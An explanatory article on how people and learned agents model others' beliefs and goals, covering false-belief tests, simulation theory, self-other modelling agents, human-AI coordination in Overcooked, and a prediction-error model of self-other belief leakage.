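# How learned agents model themselves and others, and when modelling turns into mirroring

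## What it means to model another agent, and what mirroring is

Any system that deals with people or other agents has to anticipate them, so it needs some representation of what they know, what they want and what they are likely to do. Psychologists have studied this ability in children and adults for about fifty years. Computer scientists study it in game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models, which learn from text how to continue text and are the basis of today's AI assistants. In all these cases, the agent doing the anticipating has knowledge and goals of its own, and can confuse them with the other agent's.

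Suppose an AI assistant manages a shared drive. On Monday a user saves a budget file in a folder called Drafts. On Tuesday, while the user is away, a colleague moves the file to a folder called Archive, and the assistant logs the move. On Wednesday the user returns and asks the assistant where to look. The assistant believes the file is in Archive, while the user presumably still believes it is in Drafts. ("Belief" here means only information that a person or system acts on, true or not.) An assistant that keeps track of both beliefs sends the user to Archive and mentions the move, because the user has no other way of knowing about it.

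Modelling the user can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is *projection*, which means treating another agent as if it shared one's own knowledge, goals or policy. For example, the assistant may assume the user also saw the move and answer "with the other old budgets", which doesn't help someone who has never heard that budgets go to the archive. The other is *adoption*, which means letting another agent's belief, role or behaviour replace one's own. This happens if the user adds "it's in Drafts, isn't it?" and the assistant agrees, even though the log of the move is still in its memory. *Mirroring* covers both errors. A state or behaviour passes from one party to the other, and the modelling agent no longer represents the two separately.

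Psychologists call projection "egocentric bias" and adoption "altercentric bias". Kirsch, Tanzer and colleagues measured both through touch in *Mothers are more egocentric towards their own child's bodily feelings* (2023). Two people sat side by side, each unable to see their own forearm, while an experimenter stroked both arms at once with either the same material or different ones. Suppose a woman feels soft cotton while she watches a scouring sponge go over her neighbour's arm. If she rates the sponge as more pleasant for her neighbour than she does when both of them get the sponge, she shows egocentric bias. If seeing the sponge makes her rate her own cotton as less pleasant, she shows altercentric bias. Researchers still disagree about how the brain's representations of self and other overlap, but according to Kirsch and colleagues they agree that the overlap helps only when the two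 people's experiences match.

Projection can be useful even then. Mothers in the study projected more onto their own child than onto an unfamiliar one, possibly because a parent who feels cold is right to add a layer to a child who is still warm. Whether that counts as mirroring depends on whether the parent could also report that the child feels fine.

### The terms

*Agent modelling*, the broadest term, means predicting another agent's actions, goals or beliefs from observations of it. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the modelled agent. A model of actions estimates P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after history H. Neither the modeller nor the modelled agent needs a mind. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player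 of a game tallies how often the opponent has taken each action and treats the tallies as the opponent's strategy. A tally would predict the returning user quite well, since they have opened Drafts every morning for a week and will probably open it again. It would do badly once a colleague mentions the move to the user over lunch, because a tally doesn't represent what the user knows.

*Theory of mind* means representing an agent's knowledge, beliefs and intentions, including false beliefs, and using those representations to predict or to act. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978) introduced the phrase, and said that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". Usage has since changed. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), Quesque, Apperly and colleagues asked a panel of researchers about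 the vocabulary. Ninety per cent accepted "mentalizing" as the name for the ability to attribute mental states, and 80% would reserve "theory of mind" for one way of doing so, which is to use folk knowledge about how minds work. Writers on AI mostly still use "theory of mind" in the broad sense, for the ability itself.

The chimpanzee definition rightly includes the self. A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own knowledge, goals, role or likely behaviour. The assistant's self-model would include the fact that the move is in its own log. *Self-other distinction* means keeping track of which beliefs, goals, actions and statements are one's own and which are another's. A system with an accurate self-model and a good model of its user could still fail at this by attributing the user's belief to itself, or its own belief to the user.

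Finally, a *contrastive signal* is any observation, label, reward or loss term whose value depends on whether it concerns self or other. (A loss is the error score that training is designed to lower.) Suppose the user opens Drafts before asking anything. That click is consistent with believing the file is in Drafts, not with believing it is in Archive, so it is evidence that the user's belief differs from the assistant's. If the user had watched the move, they would have opened Archive, and an assistant with a single belief for both parties would have predicted the click correctly.

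### The false-belief test

The file story follows the plot of a famous experiment in *Beliefs about beliefs* (Wimmer and Perner, 1983), which showed short sketches to children aged three to nine. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and leaves the room. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green box. Maxi comes back wanting his chocolate, and the child watching has to point to where he will look.

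None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, because in about four out of five errors by four- to six-year-olds, the child still remembered where the object had been at first. Children who understood the protagonist's mistaken belief could also reason from it. In some sketches, the protagonist then wanted to deceive a rival or help a friend. Children who had passed the first question correctly answered 85% of the time that he would send the rival to the place where the object really was and the friend to the empty one.

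The test works because the right answer differs from what the child believes. Had Maxi watched the move, a child could say "green" by consulting nothing but her own knowledge, and the experimenter would learn nothing about whether she represents Maxi's. With Maxi misinformed, "green" looks like projection. A failure is still harder to interpret than a pass, since the child also has to follow two characters, remember two places and hold back an answer she knows to be true. (Babies may start with the opposite leaning, as the title of *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* suggests.)

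Many other tests lack this feature. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic ones and concluded that most do not require the subject to represent another's mental state. They argue that a proper test must require the subject to keep its own mental state separate from the other's ("non-merging") and must be impossible to pass using a simpler process ("mentalizing"). Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, point out that non-merging is hard to guarantee for a language model. The model usually receives the whole story as input, including the parts that a character missed, so a correct answer may reflect the character's belief or just the model's complete view of events.

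### Simulation and theory

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have debated two accounts of how people reach conclusions like "Maxi thinks it is in the blue box". *Simulation theory* holds that people apply their own mental processes to the other person's situation. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives the example of a chess player who predicts her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's position and goals, deciding what to do, and attributing that decision to the opponent. *Theory-theory* holds that people apply generalisations about minds, learned or innate, such as the rule that somebody who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, take that action. Similarly, an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave in a storm by working it out from aerodynamics,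 as in theory-theory, or by building a model and testing it, as in simulation, where one's own mind serves as the model.

Simulation needs little additional machinery because it reuses the simulator's own, but that reuse also makes it prone to error. By default, the simulator attributes her own current states to the other person, which works when both are in much the same situation. Otherwise, she has to quarantine her own beliefs and preferences, keeping them out of the simulated decision, and that takes effort. If she fails, she projects them onto the other person. The standard example of projection is the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to assume that others know what they know. Presumably, the simulator could also keep a belief she had taken on only for the simulation, which would be adoption.

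An agent that predicts others from a theory can make a different mistake, which is to apply a bad rule confidently. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) describes an experiment in which a child and an adult sit before two dishes of beads, a round one with red and green beads and a square one with only yellow. Both see a bead go from the round dish into an opaque bag, but only the child knows that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks the bead is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly say red. A child who projected their own knowledge would say green, a child who simulated the adult's ignorance would say that the adult cannot tell, and a child who guessed would sometimes say yellow, which none did. The children seem to apply a rule that someone who doesn't know the answer will get it wrong. Adults use bad rules too. In another study that Saxe cites, husbands and wives rated how far each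 was responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, then predicted the other's ratings. Both took credit and blame about equally, but each expected the other to claim the good events and disown the bad.

Saxe concludes that simulation alone cannot explain how people understand other minds, though she grants that it explains the curse of knowledge well. Many theorists have since settled on hybrids of simulation and theory, and the boundary between the two was never very clear. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that imagining being another person takes a theory, just as imagining being a suspension bridge in a gale takes some knowledge of physics. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who both defend simulation, answered that the bridge calls for a theory because it is so unlike the person imagining it, whereas one human mind can run the same process as another.

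On that answer, simulating another agent is easy only if the agent is like the simulator. A language model meets this condition when it predicts a second copy of itself, but may not when it predicts a tired accountant. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, still proposes as a principle that machines simulate others from themselves, but only when they lack evidence about the other agent. A second principle is that they continually update from experience.

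### Imitating and modelling

Modelling an agent means predicting its behaviour without adopting it, while imitating an agent means reproducing its behaviour. Imitation is often useful. A learner who copies a skilled driver does not have to learn by trial which manoeuvres cause crashes, and does not even need to know the driver's reasons, provided the learner sees what the driver sees. Imitation becomes an error when the agent being copied acts on knowledge or goals that the copier lacks, or when the copier knows better, as the assistant does about the file.

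The calculation behind prediction and imitation can be identical, which makes the error easy to commit. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, demonstrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the prize box, 1 or 2 with probability ½ each. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box. A statistical model built from records of the expert predicts the expert flawlessly. Before the choice it gives each box ½, and once the expert has opened box a, Bayes' rule gives

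P(θ = a | a) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so the prize is certain to be there. Now let the model choose. It cannot see θ, so it picks a box at random and then applies the same formula to its own pick. Whichever box it took, it comes out certain of the prize. It has treated a guess of its own as if the expert's knowledge stood behind it.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). The model did not choose the action for the expert's reasons, so the action is not evidence about θ. Then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½, and the chance of a prize is also ½. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

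The problem gets worse with repetition. Ortega and colleagues also set up a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. A model then imitated the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. When it counted its own past pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs, because it treated each pull as if the expert had made it. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, and the argument rests on the two-box derivation. As an example in language, the paper imagines a fast-food bot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts the correction that there are tacos instead, and then goes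 back to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu.

### What a network holds and how it learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises these lists layer by layer until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as where a file is. Researchers look for one by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read that information from the activations. To test whether the network uses the information, they alter the pattern and see whether the output changes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that models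 predicting text can infer, at least roughly, what the writer believes and intends, and that these inferred states shape the output much as a person's beliefs shape what they say. But no part of the network is labelled "self" or "other", and the same weights process sentences about the assistant and sentences about the user.

Training starts from random weights. The network produces an output for an example, a loss function scores it, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated many times. In pre-training, the long first phase on large amounts of text, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Developers then train the network further on example dialogues and by *reinforcement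 learning*, in which the network acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The reward may come from a program or from an *overseer*, the person or system that evaluates, trains or corrects the AI system. In their usual form, loss and reward depend only on the network's outputs. If the network uses a single belief for both the assistant and the user, and this gives the right output on every training example, training does not push it to represent their beliefs separately.

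The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary learning keeps self and other apart or whether something must mark the difference. Ordinary text contains many lies, quarrels and misunderstandings, so a network that gave every character in a novel the same beliefs would predict the next line badly. But in the two-box result, a model that predicted the expert perfectly could not tell its own choice from an informed one. To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose a fully contrastive training signal, in which the same word trains the network differently depending on who produced it. For tokens that come from outside, they score the network on what actually came ("factual teaching"). For its own actions, the network acts first, an expert then reveals what the expert would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the network had given to the expert's action ("counterfactual teaching").

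This requires an expert who is available during training. Recordings alone are generally not enough, however many there are, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Ortega and colleagues concede, though, that the problem nearly disappears when observations reveal enough of what the expert knew. How much of an assistant's work is like that, and how much resembles the two boxes, is an empirical question. The brain may have a marker of its own, since it sends a copy of its motor commands to the sensory system. Some researchers think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

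## Predicting others with one's own policy

A program can simulate its opponent, as a chess player does. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes such a program for simple grid games, called Self Other-Modeling. Each player has a goal that the other cannot see, and the reward depends on both goals. The players see the whole board but cannot communicate, so each has to work out the other's goal from its moves.

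### One network in two seats

The agent has a single neural network, f, with three inputs: the state of the board from the seat of the player about to move, that player's goal, and an estimate of the other player's goal. Its main output is a probability for each possible action. When the agent chooses its own move, it computes

f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other),

where z_self is its goal and z̃_other is its current guess about the other player's. To predict the other player's move, it runs the same network with the same weights and swaps the inputs:

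f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self).

Here s_other is the same board with the labels for "me" and "the other player" exchanged.

At the start of a game, the guess gives every possible goal equal weight. After the other player moves, the agent checks what probability the swapped network gave that move. Suppose the player stepped left, which the network would have done with probability 0.7 if the goal slot held "orange" and 0.1 if it held "cyan". The loss, −log p, is about 0.36 for orange and 2.30 for cyan. The agent then uses gradient descent to update the guess while keeping the weights fixed, which shifts the guess towards orange. It normally takes ten gradient steps per observed move, using a smooth approximation of the goal because gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice. Then it feeds the most likely goal into its own decision. The weights change only after the game, through ordinary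 reinforcement learning on the agent's own reward.

With the swapped formula, the agent projects a little of its own knowledge onto its partner. The third slot normally holds a guess about the other agent's goal, but when the agent simulates its partner, it fills the slot with its own true goal, which the real partner has yet to find out.

### Three games

In the coin game, two players walk around a board with twelve coins in three colours. Each player has a target colour and ten moves. Both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins they collected in the first player's colour, plus the square for the second player's colour, minus the square for the third colour. Four coins in each target colour earn 16 + 16 = 32, while four, two and two coins in the three colours earn only 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. A player who doesn't know the partner's colour can't tell which of the other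 two colours raises the reward and which lowers it.

Raileanu and colleagues compared their Self Other-Modeling agent with three others. One had no model of its partner, one had an extra output that predicted the partner's next action, and one had a separate network for those predictions. The two predicting agents were right about half the time, yet they collected as many harmful coins as coins in the partner's colour. The Self Other-Modeling agent collected clearly more of the partner's colour than of the harmful one, and earned the highest reward of the four. Predicting the partner's next action apparently helped little without an explicit estimate of the partner's goal.

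In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items, the recipes overlap, and there are enough items for only one player to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the comparison agents, which won about 15–20%. It lost by a wide margin to an agent that was given its opponent's true goal.

In the door game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to a goal. Self Other-Modeling still did better on average, but by a smaller margin. An agent can simulate a partner walking to a goal only if it has learned to walk to goals itself, so each agent had to master both roles before its own policy became useful for predicting the other's actions. The agent also needed more moves to identify the goal, which left less time to act on it. Across the three games, the agent identified the right goal and kept that estimate until the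 end in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

The method adds no parameters for the other agent and needs no records of past opponents. But it takes longer to train than the alternatives, because the agent has to run gradients through the network at every step of every game. Its main weakness is the assumption that both agents would act alike given the same goal and the same board. The agent can adjust only its estimate of the other's goal, so it has to attribute every difference in habit to a difference in goal. If a partner who wants cyan has learned to approach it from the left, the agent in the example above will infer orange, and further steps to the left will make it more confident.

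The three games hardly test this. The door game drew its players from five agents with separate policies, but all five had learned together by the same method. Raileanu and colleagues left for future work the cases where partners differ from the self or where the agent first meets them after training.

### A network that only watches

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an observer network, ToMnet, which never plays and so has no policy of its own to reuse. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing the agent's character. A second part does the same for the current episode, to capture the agent's present state of mind. A third combines both summaries with the current state of the maze to predict what the agent will do next. Because the training data come from many different agents, the weights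 encode what agents generally do, and the two summaries encode what is particular to the agent being observed.

In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observer on 120 agents of three kinds and tested it on 120 new ones. The first kind was blind, the second saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and the third had both the window and a memory. The observer told the kinds apart from their behaviour, without labels. It also split the memoryless agents into those that followed walls on the right and those that followed walls on the left, a difference the researchers had not known about.

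"Machine Theory of Mind" then tested ToMnet on a version of the Maxi story. An agent sees its favourite object, then walks away to reach a required waypoint. When it arrives, the objects may swap places. ToMnet observes the whole maze, including swaps outside the agent's field of view. It correctly predicted that an agent would head back to the old location if it could not see the swap, but not if it could. However, ToMnet overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent, an error in the direction of projecting its own knowledge onto the agent.

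ToMnet's training targets were all other agents' actions, so predicting from its own full view of the maze raised the loss whenever an agent acted on incomplete information. Surprisingly, the result held even when the training data contained no swaps. Presumably, everything an agent with a small window does shows that it responds only to what it has seen, and ToMnet could generalise from this to swaps.

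ToMnet needs a great deal of data about other agents, whereas Self Other-Modeling needs none before the game begins. Once trained, though, ToMnet characterizes a new agent in a single pass, without gradient descent during play. It does worst with agents unlike those in its training set. An observer trained on agents with nearly fixed habits predicts erratic ones badly, and vice versa. To make it predict beliefs as well as actions, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on belief reports from the agents themselves, and they doubted that this would scale to the real world. They also never gave the observer a limited view or a task of its own, so it had no goals to confuse with another agent's.

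### Self-play meets people

Many game-playing agents contain no explicit model of their partner but can still project their own behaviour onto it. In *self-play* an agent trains with copies of itself, so its policy is fitted to a partner who does what it would do. Self-play produced superhuman players of Go, where a wrong guess about the opponent is usually harmless. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the machine prepares for the opponent's best reply, which would give it 3 points, and a human blunder gives it 7 instead. In the cooperative one, it heads for the branch worth 8 if both players choose well, but a human blunder leaves both with 1.

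To measure the damage, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. The game has five kitchens, some cramped and some with the equipment split between the cooks. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained two networks to imitate them, each on a different half of the recordings. One network served as a practice partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human during tests.

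The self-play agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent that practised with an imitation of a human did much better. With 60 real participants, it beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over plain self-play was significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed games in which people had mostly played around with the AI, and just short of significant (p = 0.06) with those games included. People are better than the stand-in at working out what a stubborn partner wants, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of agent.

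The failures look like projection. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited for its human partner to collect a finished soup there while the human was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected all traffic to go one way round and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Carroll and colleagues also used the self-play policies to predict what the human participants would do. The predictions were poor, and the policies often assigned high probability to the wrong action.

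Even so, an agent can fail with a stranger without mispredicting it, because the agent may end up in a situation it has never practised. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing self-play agents from training runs that differed only in their random starting points. They then trained a second set of agents, also in self-play, but started the practice games from positions that had come up when mismatched agents played together.

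| Kitchen | Self-play agent with itself | With an agent from another run | With an agent from another run, after practice from varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In three kitchens, an agent that had never played with an unfamiliar partner lost between a third and two thirds of its score when paired with one. Practice from varied positions recovered most of the loss, so Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the failure to unfamiliar situations and consider the original game a poor test of coordination. Carroll and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely, because their planning program could compute a good move from any position and still did badly with the human stand-in. The program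 apparently failed because it kept expecting its partner to move as fast as possible.

Both explanations are probably right. The cooks in these kitchens can see everything, so an agent that can recover from surprises hardly needs to know why its partner caused them. The varied positions came from games between different agents, so the training did include other agents' habits, though only through their effects on the kitchen, such as where they had left the onions. When Gessler and colleagues hid information from the players in a new version of the game, practice from varied positions was no longer enough.

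### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Agents now cope much better with unfamiliar partners than they did in the experiments of 2018 and 2019. Strouse, McKee and colleagues presented an early remedy in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained an agent with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, so that it practised with beginners as well as experts. This avoided the expense of recording people, but each agent was still trained in only one kitchen.

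Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them, and trained each agent only with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues had suggested much the same experiment in 2019. In a small test game, two players had to walk to different green squares, and ordinary self-play agents settled on habits such as "I go up, you go down" that failed with anyone trained separately. The agent trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. In *Overcooked*, it also did better with people than agents trained on a varied population, and participants preferred it. Training on many layouts presumably helps because arbitrary habits are hard to keep when the layout changes every game.

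In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a task in which both had to go to the same one of two goals. When the partner and the goal locations were both new, the agent trained by Jha's method earned about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. This second agent had practised with six others, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training. It was also trained to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

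Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two *Overcooked* kitchens. The team's own agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically on them. It had the best average score, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

A probe could also read the partner's stage of training from the agent's activations, more accurately as the game went on, but it could not do so for the agent that had trained only with itself. The first agent also adjusted its behaviour to its partner's skill. With a skilled partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, relying on the partner to help fill it, and with a weak one it walked to a pot that needed just one more onion. This suggests that an agent learns to represent differences between partners when it trains with varied partners. However, the two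 agents differed in both their training partners and the prediction term, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. Zhang and colleagues add that the activations capture broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions.

Other work from 2026 moves further from the assumption that partners are alike. In one set of kitchens in *NestRL* (2026), partners differ in which recipes they can cook, so an agent that judges a partner by its own abilities will wait for dishes the partner can't make. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extends the tests to teams of three. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with deliberately imperfect partners bumped into people less often, but still generally scored lower with people than with AI partners. The study attributes the lower scores to participants' uneven experience of the game.

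### A robot that checks for likeness

An agent could also check whether another is similar enough before relying on the similarity. Kaipa, Bongard and Meltzoff (2010), in *Self discovery enables robot social cognition*, built a robot that checked whether another's body was similar to its own. They took the idea from Meltzoff's theory that infants begin to understand other people by recognising them as "like me", matching the movements they see to movements they have felt themselves make.

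The student robot had a main body and two limbs. Its program contained the shape and size of each part but not how the parts were connected. The robot made ten random movements and recorded how its body tilted each time. Then it searched through simulated bodies, changing one slightly and keeping the change if the simulated tilts came closer to the real ones. After fifty rounds, it had a fairly accurate model of itself.

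Next, the robot watched another robot through two cameras and built a simulation of it from the images. It then searched for a way to drive its own simulated body that reproduced the other robot's movements. If it found one, it accepted the other robot as a teacher and could carry out the movement with its real body.

The student had two candidate teachers. One had the student's body plan, with the second limb attached to the end of the first. The other had the same three parts, but with a limb on each side of the main body. Over 30 trials, the student's imitation error fell significantly for the first teacher and stayed almost flat for the second. Looks played little part in the decision because the student compared how the parts moved relative to one another. By design, a larger or more distant teacher would still have qualified.

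The student assumed from the start that other robots were somewhat like itself. It had three parts, so it modelled every candidate with three parts, and it would have modelled a five-part robot as a three-part one that fit badly. The test was also narrow because it used only two very simple teachers. But the student kept its model of itself separate from its model of the teacher, and it copied the teacher only after comparing them.

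Self Other-Modeling already computes a loss that could serve the same purpose. If the loss stays high whichever goal the agent tries, the agent's own policy predicts the other player poorly, and it should switch to a model learned from others. A low loss is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the two have acted alike so far. They might well do that if they had seen the same things, and they could still act differently once one sees something the other misses.

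## Why only differing experience can teach whose belief is whose

A learner that tracks both its own belief and its partner's has to update both as evidence comes in, and evidence that should change only one can also change the other. This mixing is hard to detect or correct as long as both agents see the same things. A simple model of belief updating shows why, and neuroscientists at University College London have tested the model on people.

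The model is based on *prediction errors*, the differences between what a learner expected and what it observed. Neuroscientists have found brain activity that follows these errors, and some of it concerns other individuals. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain*, a review by Joiner, Piva and colleagues (2017), describes rats that released more dopamine when another rat received a reward than when the reward went to an empty box, though less than when they received it themselves. A brain that responds to others' outcomes as well as its own needs some way to tell the two apart.

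### Two beliefs and a leak

Ereira, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Social training reconfigures prediction errors to shape Self-Other boundaries*, used a game set in a shop that sells umbrellas and sunshades. The probability that the next customer will buy an umbrella changes slowly with the weather. The participant estimates that probability by watching one sale after another, and a manager estimates it from different evidence. On "shared" trials the manager sees the sale too. On "privileged" trials the manager is in the back room and doesn't see it. On "decoy" trials both watch security footage of a sale from last week, but only the participant knows it is old. The participant has to track both the real probability and the manager's mistaken idea of it.

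Let an umbrella count as 1 and a sunshade as 0. After each trial, the participant's own belief changes by this rule:

new B_self = B_self + α·PE_self + δ·(0.5 − B_self) + λ·PE_other

PE is the prediction error, the outcome an agent saw minus its prior belief. The participant's own error counts as 0 on decoy trials, because old footage isn't evidence about today's weather, and the manager's counts as 0 on privileged trials. The learning rate α sets how far a belief moves towards each new outcome, so at α = 0.2 it moves a fifth of the way. The δ term represents forgetting, which pulls the belief back towards 0.5, its value without any evidence. The last term is the *self-other leak*, whose size, λ, is the share of the other agent's prediction error that wrongly updates one's own belief.

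A parallel rule updates the belief that the participant attributes to the manager:

new B_other = B_other + α·PE_other + δ·(0.5 − B_other) + λ·PE_self

A leak in the first rule produces adoption, because the misleading footage changes what the participant believes about the weather. A leak in the second produces projection, because sales the manager didn't know about change what the participant thinks the manager believes.

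Suppose α is 0.2 and both beliefs start at 0.5, where forgetting has no effect. The participant then sees a 1 and the manager sees a 0, so their errors are +0.5 and −0.5. (In the game this would take a privileged trial and a decoy trial, but a single step keeps the arithmetic simple.) Without a leak, the beliefs become 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With λ = 0.1, each agent's error partly cancels the other's, and the beliefs become 0.55 and 0.45. With λ = 0.2, the errors cancel completely and both beliefs stay at 0.5, so the two models have merged and no evidence can make them differ.

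The table adds two other cases, again with α = 0.2. Each cell gives the participant's own belief, followed by the belief attributed to the manager.

| What each agent sees | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant sees 1, manager sees 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Participant sees 1, manager sees nothing | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
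| Both see 1 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.70 and 0.70 |

### What shared experience leaves open

In the bottom row, a leak only makes both beliefs move further, as a faster learning rate would. Both beliefs reach 0.7 with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, and also with α = 0.4 and no leak. The two learners give identical answers even though the first has merged the two agents completely and the second keeps them perfectly separate.

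More shared trials don't make the leak any less uncertain. If the beliefs start out equal and both agents see every outcome, their errors are equal on every trial, and apart from forgetting, each update is (α + λ) × PE. We can estimate the sum α + λ from such data, but not how it divides between the two. Statisticians call such parameters *unidentifiable* because different values predict exactly the same data. A single sale that the manager misses can separate them, because the belief attributed to the manager then stays at 0.5 only if λ is zero.

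However, shared observations do carry information about the leak once the two beliefs differ. Suppose the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.4, and then both agents see a 1. A learner with α = 0.4 and no leak moves to 0.76 and 0.64, while one with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 moves to 0.78 and 0.62. So the leak can be detected only if the agents started with different beliefs or had different experiences at some point, but their experiences need not differ on every trial.

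The leak also has to be observable. An experimenter can ask participants what they think the manager believes, but a learner on its own has to see the other agent act on what it believes, as the user of the shared drive did by clicking on Drafts.

The claim that only differing experience can teach whose belief is whose holds for a learner that has to work out the separation from its observations. A designer could instead build in the separation by fixing λ at zero, or someone could tell the learner that the manager missed the sale and what follows from that.

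### Training people to share

Ereira and colleagues tested whether the amount of shared experience changes the leak in people. On the first day, each participant played a simplified game as the manager, and later participants had to track the beliefs of these real earlier players. On the second day, participants trained with two managers, one shown as a male cartoon figure and the other as a female one. With one manager, 50% of the 448 trials were shared, and with the other, 12.5% were. Participants were not told about this difference. After every four to nine sales, they were asked for either their own estimate or the manager's, and they received no feedback on their answers.

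Twenty-four hours later, 40 adults played with both managers again in a brain scanner. This time, a third of the trials were shared with each manager, so the two games were statistically identical. Participants still did worse with the manager from the high-sharing game (p = 0.013). The difference came from questions about their own estimate (p = 0.005), while they predicted both managers equally well (p = 0.89).

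The team fitted 72 versions of the learning rule to the answers. The best version included a leak for the high-sharing manager but not for the low-sharing one. The leak was the same size in both directions, but participants learned more slowly for themselves than for the manager, so the leaked errors weighed more heavily in their own beliefs. This may be why adoption did more harm than projection. Ereira and colleagues also report that the two beliefs, as reconstructed from the models, were more strongly correlated for the high-sharing manager on the test day. However, the figures for that result conflict, since F(1, 39) = 3.8 gives a p of about 0.06, not the printed p < 0.001.

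The brain scans also support this. A classifier trained to identify from the scans whether a prediction error belonged to the participant or the manager beat chance for the low-sharing manager but not for the high-sharing one, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.041). Noisy data could also make a classifier fail, so the team ran the opposite test. They trained a program to read the size of the participant's own errors from the scans, then used it to read the size of the manager's. This worked only for the high-sharing manager (p = 0.009 for the difference), which suggests that the brain represented that manager's errors and the participant's own in similar patterns. Participants with a larger leak relative to their learning rate also showed a larger difference between the managers on this second test (r = 0.41).

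The brain may track how much a person shares with different people. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, followed a running estimate of how likely the next trial was to be shared. People whose activity followed this estimate more strongly also showed more change in their error patterns, but this correlation was significant only after the team excluded two outliers.

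The training also affected a task that involved no learning. Participants looked at a picture of a room with patterns on two walls and a figure facing one of them, and judged whether they, or the figure, could see a given number of target patterns. Forty-six adults did the task before and after the training, with the two managers as the figures. To correct for practice, the team subtracted any change on trials where an arrow replaced the figure. After this correction, performance improved with the low-sharing manager and got worse with the high-sharing one (p = 0.009). The same shift appeared even when both viewpoints gave the same answer, leaving nothing to confuse. Ereira and colleagues suggest that people with a merged model look at the scene on behalf of both agents at once, which slows them down. The shift could also mean that the training changed something more general than the ability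 to keep viewpoints apart.

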